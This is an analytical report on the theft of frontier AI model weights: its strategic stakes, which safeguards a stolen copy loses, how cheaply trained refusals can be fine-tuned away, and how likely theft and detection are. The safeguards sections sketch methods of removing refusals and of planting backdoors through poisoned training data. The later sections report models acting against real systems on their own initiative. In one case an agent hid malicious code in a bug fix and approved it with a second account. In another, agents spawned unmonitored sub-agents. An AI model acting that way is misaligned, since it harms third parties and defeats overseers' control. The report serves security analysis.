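If half the time is spent waiting for chips, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 5), or about 1.7. Five months with the stolen model would then produce a little over eight months' work, a gain of just over three months. Both estimates of the gain, 3 months and 20, are somewhat too high because the thief would already have some help from open-weight models. The gap between them is still large, and it explains much of the disagreement about how important a theft would be.

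### The argument that a theft could be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the United States to invest trillions of dollars in building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he argued that this investment would not matter if China could steal the weights or the key research secrets. He wanted the United States to protect these as carefully as the plans for its newest bombers and submarines. At the time, he wrote, the companies were "basically just handing superintelligence to the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party.

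His argument holds up best for a model that can do AI research itself. Copying such a model would be like hiring the victim's whole research department many times over for the price of the chips. Because each improvement would help produce the next, a delay of a few months could grow into an enormous difference in ability. A thief who steals a model that can't yet do this research gets a useful product that will soon be out of date.

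*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes the theft of a leading company's model. An invented American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and its competitors stay three to nine months behind. China gathers its new chips into one huge centre with about a tenth of the world's computing power for AI, roughly as much as a single top American company has. This isn't enough to keep up once OpenBrain's models automate programming and begin to take over the research. In the short version of *AI 2027*, China steals the weights because it is falling behind in software.

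The story has China steal a model at the moment when the model is most useful for research, and gives it enough chips to use what it has stolen. If either condition were missing, the theft would achieve much less. The authors have moved their forecast dates since, but the theft has stayed in the story. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the organisation behind AI 2027, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American rivals, while China's leading company is more than six months behind. Chinese spies inside the American companies report on the new model, and the government orders its hackers to take it. (The theft is "not subtle", but it works.)

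Both scenarios are useful for working out what would follow if a theft happened and research sped up so much, but they are not evidence that either will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains why a lead of only three months could matter so much if research did speed up. Whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong incentive to use it immediately, which gives whoever is about to come second a strong incentive to prevent that. The post mentions military strikes on data centres and a peace deal as possibilities. Stealing the weights would be a much less drastic way than a strike for the side in second place to close the gap.

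A theft by itself could only make the thief and the victim equal, because the victim keeps the original. To gain a monopoly, the thief would also have to improve the model much faster than the victim did, or destroy the victim's ability to use its own copy. Some warnings about theft therefore go too far. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, for example, warns of a Chinese monopoly on advanced general intelligence.

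### The argument that it would matter less

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the computing that went into training it. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could get round export controls on chips by distilling what American models have learned, and the point is stronger for stolen weights. But the saving happens only once. The thief still needs its own chips to run the model, test ideas, and train a successor before the stolen model becomes outdated.

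A country short of chips would have to divide them between running the stolen model and running experiments. If it ran a million copies of the model as researchers, they would produce ideas faster than the remaining chips could test them. The victim, with more chips, could get more out of the same model and would probably have a newer one by then. On this view, a theft could bring the thief close behind the leader for a while but not put it ahead.

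Customers also help the victim improve its models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* suggests that closed companies may pull ahead of open-weight developers by training their models continuously on user feedback. A stolen file would contain only what the model had learned by the day of the theft. The owner would keep collecting feedback from millions of people, while a secret user could get it only from its own staff. The newsletter also argues that, in the long run, economics will matter more than technical ability in how open models compete with closed ones. A secret copy brings in no revenue to pay for the next model.

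The second part of the argument is that close substitutes for a stolen model are free to download. At the end of 2026, stealing a model gets a thief much more than downloading one only if the stolen model is unreleased or the thief wants it for hacking. China's developers are good enough to provide some of those substitutes themselves. As Toner (2026) told the Senate, they are innovative, and it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that their progress rests solely on theft.

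This argument fits the present evidence better, because the gaps that Raschka and others have measured are short and models still depend on people and chips to improve. But it could weaken quickly if a company kept a model private for a year and used it to build the next one. The published gap would stay at about three months while the real gap grew, and outsiders wouldn't see how much a thief could gain. Someone protecting a model in 2028 therefore can't rely on the gap measured in 2026.

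### What the victim would lose

The victim of a theft loses sales if the thief sells the model, publishes it, or uses it to improve a competing product. A theft by an intelligence agency might cost the victim almost no revenue, since the agency was never going to be a large customer. An article in The Cipher Brief predicts that Chinese companies that copy American models will offer similar abilities at much lower prices. It compares them with the telecoms company Huawei, which the US Justice Department accused in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs. The article also cites an FBI estimate that Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year, but that figure covers the whole economy and can't be used to estimate the loss from one stolen model.

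The effect on investment depends on how likely companies think theft is. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $400 million a month above its running costs for six months, until a free model catches up. The total is $2.4 billion. If a thief publishes the weights after two months, the model earns only $800 million and the company loses $200 million on it.

But the company has to decide before it knows whether the model will be stolen. With a 10% chance of theft, it can expect to earn $2.24 billion, so it should still build the model. The investment stops making sense only if the chance is above 87%. For a model that earns half as much each month, that threshold is 25%. It would therefore take a much lower risk of theft to discourage projects with thin margins than to discourage the most profitable ones.

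AI companies already have to live with short leads. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, an open-weight model matched GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of tests in July 2024, and another had nearly matched GPT-4o by that December. Investment continued, and Anthropic's spending on computing has grown enormously since 2023. This is fairly good evidence that losing one model's lead doesn't deter investors if they expect the company to produce a better one. Losing the research secrets behind the better model might worry them more.

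A lead also gives a company time to be careful. A company three months ahead can test a model for dangerous behaviour for two months and still release it first. If a rival is running a stolen copy and skips the tests, the company would fall behind during those two months. Its managers, or its government, may then decide there isn't time for the tests.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) illustrates the danger of theft with AI 2027, a story in which a theft sets off a sprint to copy and expand the stolen system. The paper expects such competition to bring governments and AI companies closer together, with tighter controls. It also expects mistrust to make it harder for countries to check that others are keeping to any safety agreement.

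A theft would add less pressure to hurry if competition were already close. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been close enough that each has good reason to hurry even without a theft. But if the Chinese government stole a model, it would be a new kind of competitor, and politicians who had tolerated a delay while an American rival caught up might not tolerate one that helped China.

The victim also has to know about the theft, or at least suspect it, before it puts pressure on anyone. Even a false rumour of a theft could start a race. If the stolen model was unreleased, the obvious commercial response is to release it immediately and compete, as Banerjee expects. The company might not have finished testing the model by then.

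## What happens to the safeguards in a stolen copy

Most of the safeguards against misuse of a closed model run on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies only the weights doesn't get them. The thief does get any safeguards trained into the model, but can usually remove them for far less than the theft cost.

| Safeguard | Where it is | In a stolen copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Separate software on the developer's servers | Lost at once |
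| Account checks and bans | The developer's customer records | Lost at once |
| Monitoring of conversations | The developer's servers | Lost at once |
| Repairs, and the power to withdraw the model | The developer's control over the computers that run it | Lost at once |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Still there until the thief removes them |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Nowhere, since the weights never contained it | Still missing until someone adds it |

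### Filters, account checks and monitoring

In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic listed seven protections against people using its more capable models to make known biological or chemical weapons. They are filters that can block an answer in real time, later review of conversations, access controls, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, investigation of people who attempt misuse, quick fixes for new weaknesses, and security for the weights. Someone who has stolen the weights has already got past the security for them, and the other six protections work only on requests that pass through Anthropic's systems.

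The filters on Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, are separate from the model. For hacking requests, they work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A small detector reads the model's internal calculations and flags anything suspicious. A second language model reviews the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. Customers who trigger the filters usually get an answer from an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A thief might find the filtering software on the same servers and copy it too, but would have no reason to use it.

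Monitoring can catch misuse that no single request reveals. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to compare requests over time. According to ai.rud.is, some attackers have used stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic can't monitor a stolen copy this way because it never sees the requests.

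A customer who tries to trick a model into helping also risks losing the account. Before Fable 5's launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a trick that would get round its filters on any request. Anthropic reports that none of them found one, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress in a short test. That result doesn't apply to a stolen copy, because it has no filters and the thief can try as often as they like. Suppose one attempt in 500 gets past the model's trained refusals. A customer banned after ten attempts would have about a 2% chance of success, while a thief could run a program overnight that makes thousands of attempts.

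The developer also can't repair or withdraw a stolen copy. When it learns of a new way around the safeguards on its own service, it can update the filters for every customer at once, or switch the model off if the problem is serious enough. Anthropic temporarily suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their launch. A suspension like that wouldn't affect anyone with a stolen copy.

### The same weights with and without filters

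Anthropic offers the same weights under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anybody can use Fable 5, which has filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work on building rival models. Mythos 5 has the hacking filters lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations that defend important software. The company also planned to let some biologists use the model with the biology filters lifted and the hacking filters still on. In September it released the next public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

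ExploitBench gives an idea of how much the filters hold back. It uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, a model can reach up to 16 milestones, from triggering the faulty code to running code of its own choice. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56. Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same work, after 27 turns on average, so a customer who tries it will nearly always end up with Opus 4.8 or nothing. Someone who stole the weights would have Mythos 5, which by this measure is about twice as good at attacking software as the product Anthropic sells to the public.

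A company therefore can't reduce the danger by guarding its restricted model more closely than its public one. Every data centre that serves Fable 5 must hold the same weights, and a thief could take them from any of them.

Mythos 5 still refuses some requests, because Anthropic lifted the filters but left the refusals it had trained into the weights. For some of its biological tests, however, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, an earlier snapshot without the safeguards against harmful answers. The company expected this version to be roughly as capable of dangerous work as the finished model, though it didn't compare the two directly. A thief who got this version would have an unrestricted model without having to remove the trained refusals.

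### Removing trained refusals

Refusal training comes after pre-training. It mainly changes how the model responds to certain requests and leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a little more training can undo the change.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples designed for the purpose could undo its refusals. They used OpenAI's paid service for customising models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) puts the cost at less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model. Both models are now obsolete, but in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were still enough to remove safeguards from a model.

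Gomes argues from this that restricting open-weight models misses the real weakness, since closed models that customers can fine-tune have it too. Both are vulnerable to the attack, but a developer that sells fine-tuning can inspect the customer's examples, refuse to train on them, test the fine-tuned model and keep its filters running, none of which it can do for a stolen copy.

Removing the safeguards from a 2026 model costs more, but still not much. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), which describes tests by Anthropic, puts the cost for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. By RAND's classification, a criminal syndicate might spend up to $1 million on the theft itself, so removing the safeguards would add about 0.1% to that. Even if a larger model cost a hundred times as much to alter, a syndicate could still afford it.

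Many thieves wouldn't need to alter the model. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that didn't change the weights. The same techniques failed against Claude models, but Anthropic's other safeguards were also protecting those models, so we can't infer from these results how well a stolen Claude model would resist on its own.

One way researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove is to simulate the attack during training. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that this kind of fine-tuning no longer works. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported that a model protected this way withstood hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for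 Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues) tested this and another defence and found that small changes to the attack could defeat them.

The UK institute also judged in 2025 that the available protections against tampering were insufficient, as Gomes reports. The thief has the advantage because the developer can't change its defence after the theft, while the thief can spend months trying one method after another on the stolen weights.

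Gomes proposes building some of the protection into the chips instead. The chips could check which programs they were running, keep a record, and limit the computing power available to unapproved ones. Such a safeguard could still work after a theft, provided the thief had to use those chips. But a great many existing chips lack it, and a state with a large stock of ordinary H200s could use those. Gomes lists older hardware among the unsolved problems, along with checking chips on a large scale and protecting civil liberties.

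### Leaving knowledge out of training

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A thief would then have to teach the model that material, rather than uncover an ability it already has.

The best evidence that this can work comes from biology. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after removing text that could help someone make biological weapons from the training data. They tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected by other methods, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

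Three hundred million tokens is about 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books. A lone amateur would have trouble collecting that much suitable text, but a state with its own laboratories and libraries wouldn't. A thief could also skip the training and connect the stolen model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers, because O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when they put it in the question. A model with a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of theirs, may also be able to work out much of what the filter removed.

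Filtering has done less to limit hacking. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it was going to publish the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
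|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the earlier version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. They still put the released model below DeepSeek's, so on this test Moonshot avoided publishing the best open hacking model yet, which was roughly its stated aim.

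This is an imperfect test of filtering because Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model presumably started with whatever hacking ability K3 already had. A model filtered from the beginning might have ended up with less. Still, hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers. According to Constantin, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A model that can find and fix a flaw in a program already has much of the knowledge needed to attack that program. Biological weapons depend more on particular facts and techniques, which are easier to find and delete from a training set.

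Companies with closed models also have less reason to filter than Moonshot did. Anthropic wants software defenders to have Mythos 5's hacking skills and selected biologists to have its knowledge of biology. It can give these abilities to some customers and withhold them from others only because the weights contain them. So a closed model may contain more dangerous knowledge than an equally capable model whose developer planned to publish the weights.

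### Faults that come with the weights

A thief also gets the model's flaws. Mythos 5 sometimes does reckless or destructive things to finish a task, and Anthropic found signs inside the network that the model represents these actions as rule-breaking while it carries them out. In one case, several agents sharing computers used aggressive tactics against one another to finish their assigned mathematics problems.

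The most worrying examples come from tests with the filters off. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models that had internet access. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets on their own initiative, according to ai.rud.is. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent picked the wrong free software project and tried to add malicious code to it by hiding the code in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account to approve its own change.

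Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three other incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems after a mistake in an outside company's test set-up let them reach the internet. Anthropic had turned off the hacking safeguards in those tests too.

A thief who wanted a model for hacking would probably run it without filters and connected to the internet. If the model attacked a stranger by mistake, it could expose an intelligence operation that had been secret for months and harm people the thief had no wish to harm.

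Some faults may be harder to detect. Someone could plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave badly only in certain situations, by putting doctored text where a developer was likely to collect training data. Anthropic hasn't seen anyone do this successfully but says it is difficult to rule out. It was writing about government customers, whose use of its models it can't observe well enough to test the models realistically, and it would know even less about how a thief used them.

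Removing the refusals might create new faults. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security holes and didn't mention them. The resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. A thief who retrained a stolen model on malicious material could therefore end up with a model that also misleads the thief. This doesn't always happen, and Anthropic's helpful-only version seems to have stayed too cautious instead. On a small fraction of dangerous biology tasks, it still considered refusing or did worse than it could have.

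A capable thief could look for these problems by examining the weights. For a released model, the thief could also read what the developer has published about the faults it found, which for Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. No such document exists for a model stolen halfway through training. The developer's own tests may also miss problems. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

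The developer's monitoring is less thorough than the word suggests, so a thief loses less by running the model without it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models because of incidents that all occurred in a type of traffic of which it checked only 0.2%. Its staff review about 50 agent sessions a week by hand. Losing the developer's repairs probably matters more. When Anthropic finds a fault, it can retrain the model and replace the old version for all its customers. A stolen copy keeps the fault until the thief finds and removes it.

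### How much harm a stolen copy adds

Anyone can already download a strong model and remove its safeguards, so a theft adds harm only to the extent that the stolen model lets the thief do more than a free one would.

That difference shrank quickly for hacking in 2026. In July, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than earlier open-weight models but well behind the leading American ones, according to The Decoder. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. TechInformed reports that it completed a simulated 32-step break-in across about 20 machines, which the testers thought would take a human expert about 20 hours.

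GLM-5.3 was available by September. Vonk reports a test in which Anthropic had GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview each make 410 attempts to build a complete attack on known flaws in Chrome. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a second test, on flaws in free software projects, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. So by autumn, someone who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have had little advantage left in exploiting flaws like these.

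Anthropic competes with the companies that publish open-weight models, so it has an interest in showing that these models are dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly blamed a serious attack on it. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It would also weaken the case that the theft of an equally capable model would be disastrous, since a theft at first adds only one more user. But a month isn't long to prepare a serious attack, and victims can seldom tell which model an attacker used. The lack of public reports is therefore mild evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but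 not much evidence about the next year.

Biology is harder to judge because the published evidence on Mythos 5 lacks the same kind of direct comparison with open-weight models. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make known weapons. It thinks the model can't replace the rare experts a group would need to develop new ones, but it is less sure of this than it was for earlier models. Some of the evidence comes from very small trials, including one in which seven chemists worked with the model and three had only the internet. The model gave moderate help but made arithmetic mistakes and produced overly optimistic plans.

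Anthropic accepts that a very capable state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's unfiltered biology capabilities if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. In June, the company didn't think such states were prioritizing this, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market.

The harm also depends on who holds the copy. A state already employs hackers and weapons scientists, and the model would save them time and let them attempt more. But if the state kept its copy secret, few people would gain an ability to do serious harm that they didn't already have. The state would mainly escape the developer's ability to deny it access and to see its questions. In a statement of its position on open-weight models, Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China never publishes, but trains in secret and gives only to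 its military and its security ministry. Stealing a finished model would achieve the same result faster. The loss of the biology filters would hardly matter to a state that wanted the model for drones or surveillance.

Criminals have more to gain from a model without filters, but they can already get one. A group that is satisfied with GLM-5.3 can download it and spend $1,200 on removing the refusals. Theft makes sense for criminals only if the stolen model is much better, and then they might make the most money by renting out access. That would spread the harm well beyond the original group.

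A public leak gives the model to everyone with enough computing power to run it, including people who lack the skill to steal it. This matters most for biology, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people. We have almost no data on how many people would try. The closest evidence comes from the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological filters. Anthropic reviewed that period and found no clearly concerning misuse among about 50,000 contractors. But even if the review missed nothing, the true rate could statistically be as high as 3 in 50,000. At that rate, ten million people with access to a leaked model could include up to 600 who would misuse it.

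The real number might be far lower, since few people have the laboratory skills to carry out what the model describes, and most couldn't run a file of several terabytes without renting computers. It might also be higher, because people who download a leaked file don't go through even the poor vetting that outside firms gave the contractors.

Some of these dangers would be smaller if the thief added its own safeguards. A state has reasons to do so, since it would want to keep the theft secret and stop its own officials from misusing the model. It could put the copy on a closed network, record every request, and let only a few offices use it. It could also train its own filters, perhaps with an open-weight model to do the checking. A secret copy under such controls might be less likely to help a terrorist than GLM-5.3 is today.

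These controls would protect the state and its secrets, but not the foreign networks it wanted to break into or the people it wanted to watch, because hacking and surveillance would be the approved uses. They also wouldn't protect anyone if the state's copy was itself stolen or leaked. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had belonged to the US National Security Agency. A month later, a program called WannaCry used one of them to spread through about 150 countries, and locked computers in British hospitals. If a state's copy of a stolen model leaked in the same way, it would reach the public without any filters, and probably with its refusals already removed.

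## How likely a major theft is

People who give odds on a major theft often have different events in mind. This section considers how likely it is that, within the next one to three years, a full copy of a leading closed model's weights reaches someone the developer didn't authorise to have it. A copy taken from a cloud host counts, as does a compressed copy that works almost as well as the original. The theft counts even if the public or the developer never learns of it. Distillation, a stolen API key and the loss of code alone don't count.

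This section takes its definition of a "leading" developer from *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold. The question covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. In 2025 that probably meant OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the calculations below use those five.

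It helps to split the probability into parts:

chance of a theft = chance that a capable attacker tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries

chance of a publicly known theft = chance of a theft × chance that somebody discovers it and says so

The chance of success covers the whole period, because an attacker that fails once can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would give a 41% chance of at least one success.

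### Whether a capable attacker will try

Foreign states are interested in AI companies. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, which advises companies on state espionage, says spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider makes money from this threat, but Anthropic's warnings to investors about applicants with false identities support this claim. A state may be interested in a company without planning to steal its weights, though, and until recently states had little reason to plan such a theft.

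Unreleased models give a state a better reason to steal. A state that wants Anthropic's internal Model 2, for example, can't buy access to it or download anything like it. Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily for programming, for work by AI agents and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). On a test of how well models can do the work of Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. thezvi, who quotes these figures, thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad.

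A second reason appeared in early December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects messages, payments and state secrets. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, unreleased models at the two companies found the weaknesses, and the companies will not publish their methods. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. An agency that has stored years of intercepted messages could value a way to read even some of them more than any chatbot.

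That agency might not want the weights, however. A written account of the method would be far smaller than the model that found it, and easier to use. It could also look for the weaknesses with its own country's models. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to expect somebody to do so. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes their joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". The discoveries therefore make an attack on these companies more likely, but they raise the odds of weight theft by less. (An intruder who got in to look for the method might still take the weights if they were within reach.)

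A large state can easily afford to attempt a theft. By RAND's definition, a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency costs up to $10 million, and the most capable states can carry out more than a hundred a year. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A state could have reason to use one operation in a hundred on stealing model weights even if it isn't convinced that AI will decide the balance of power. A reasonable estimate is an 80% to 95% chance that at least one capable state makes a serious attempt to steal a leading model's weights within three years, if none has done so already.

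### What the defences can stop

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should keep out criminal syndicates but not states (Faisal, 2026: *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

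Two former American officials criticised the companies on the record. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at SL3, which she considers well below the level needed to resist China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security didn't match what they say about the risks of their models. She thinks they could do much more and should be required to.

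Accounts of the reviews differ slightly. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3, while *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts them at or just below it. EconoTimes also notes that the rating applies to the companies, not their models. Reuters said it could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

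Anthropic fairly objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. An outsider can read a company's policies and talk to its staff, but can't check whether the alarms work or how many people can reach the weights. An outside review could therefore rate a company one level too high or too low.

But on the question of states, Anthropic agrees with its critics. Its August 2026 risk report says the company's security standard for its more capable models covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders, and states that attack with new chains of zero-days, are out of scope, as ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic adds that no frontier developer meets that higher bar, itself included. (It has no more access to Google's systems than RAND had to Anthropic's, so the part about its rivals is an informed guess.)

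The dispute is therefore about criminals and insiders. RAND's SL3 should stop most insiders and criminal syndicates. Anthropic's own standard doesn't cover sophisticated insiders, so the company could well be a little short of SL3, and the reviewers' rating isn't far from Anthropic's description of itself.

Even a state that is "out of scope" would have to get past several security controls to take the weights. The risk report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, hardware login keys, a list of programs allowed to run, and hourly logins for the most powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked them out in the public version, without showing which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is sensible, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell how much to rely on the limits on outgoing data, which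 matter most for a file of many terabytes.

Anthropic expects preventing theft to get harder. It keeps adding computing power from several providers, and some of their data centres have less mature security than others. It also thinks AI is improving faster than defences, so attackers will become too sophisticated for defences to stop reliably.

There is no good figure for how often a state would succeed against a company near SL3. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, the fictional forecast in which China steals a leading model, offers a starting point. It defines each security level as a 95% chance of defeating a particular class of attacker that tries to steal the weights in under two months. At SL3, the attacker is a criminal syndicate or an insider.

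A company that only just met Dean's third level would lose its weights in one out of twenty such attempts. After twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one loss would be 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defence that stops a method once will probably stop it again. That lowers the chance, but a state is more likely than a syndicate to succeed on each attempt. A state that keeps trying for three years and can choose among five companies and their cloud hosts seems to have a 30% to 70% chance of success. The range is wide because nobody outside the companies knows how well their limits on outgoing data work.

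### AI in attack and defence

AI helps attackers mainly by doing work that used to need people. Anthropic (2026) reviewed cases in which hackers misused its models between December 2025 and August 2026. It concluded that models that write attack code in bulk are dangerous, but that attackers who use AI at every stage of a break-in are a greater danger because they work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources.

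Models also find flaws that nobody knew about. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of these zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic hadn't trained it specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in programming and reasoning, which make a model better at both repairing and exploiting flaws.

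Restricting such a model keeps only part of this ability from attackers. In April, Fortune (2026) reported research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download might already do much of what Mythos Preview did.

AI companies have a large advantage as defenders because they get the best models first. Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 the strongest cybersecurity models it has released, and it can use them to check its own systems. In October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. If a company used those months to fix every flaw its model could find, an attacker who later downloaded an equally good model would find few flaws left in that code.

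Using AI models to find software flaws may hurt leading states more than it helps them. States have an advantage over criminal gangs partly because they stockpile zero-days, which can stay usable for years. When models find thousands of flaws and software makers repair them, some of those zero-days stop working. The number lost is unknown because states don't publish lists of the zero-days they hold.

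This advantage depends on fixing flaws, which takes longer than finding them. AI companies also change their software constantly, which introduces new flaws.

AI companies' own agents also give attackers a possible way in. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines that held very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents without permission checks or monitoring. One of these deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how Anthropic discovered the problem. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented this, but the monitoring it added later still doesn't cover all employees or everything that runs on sensitive machines. An attacker who took over agents like these might not have needed a zero-day.

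For the next year or two, AI probably makes theft by criminals and moderately capable states more likely, because it gives them skills they lacked and most security fixes are still to come. It could raise or lower the odds of theft by China or Russia, depending on whether AI companies use their best models for their own security as eagerly as they use them for research.

### Whether anyone would find out

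In Dean's forecast, the US government discovers China's theft within a month. Detection can be much slower in practice. Google took about 19 months to catch an engineer who was uploading its files to a personal account, and some intrusions by state hackers have gone unnoticed for years.

A company can keep extensive records and still miss what is in them, as a 2026 case at Anthropic shows. Its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three incidents they broke into real systems. thezvi points out that Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its old tests after the trouble at OpenAI. A foreign intelligence service would try hard to hide its activity, which these models did not.

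Somebody also has to tell the public about the theft. A company has reasons to stay quiet, as OpenAI did about the 2023 break-in to its forum. A government might stay quiet too. If American spies learned that a Chinese agency was running a stolen model, announcing it could reveal how they knew.

This history fits a guess that three in ten weight thefts become public within a few years. The share should be higher for thefts by criminals or activists and lower for thefts by intelligence agencies.

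### Published forecasts

Few people have published odds on weight theft, and the available forecasts ask about different things.

| Forecast | Date | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll in Dean's *Security Forecast* | April 2025 | A state steals a frontier American model before 2030 | Strong consensus that one will |
| Scenario in *Security Forecast* | April 2025 | China steals the most advanced American model | Early 2027 |
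| Manifold | About May 2026 | One of four named companies discloses before 2027 that a cyberattack took its weights | 41% |
| Metaculus | 2026 | Confirmation before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in took OpenAI weights | 7% |

Dean's poll comes closest to the event defined here, because its question includes thefts that never become public. The respondents were security professionals at workshops on AI security. They know the subject well, but attendees are more likely than other experts to think the danger is serious. They also answered before the companies had made most of their recent security improvements.

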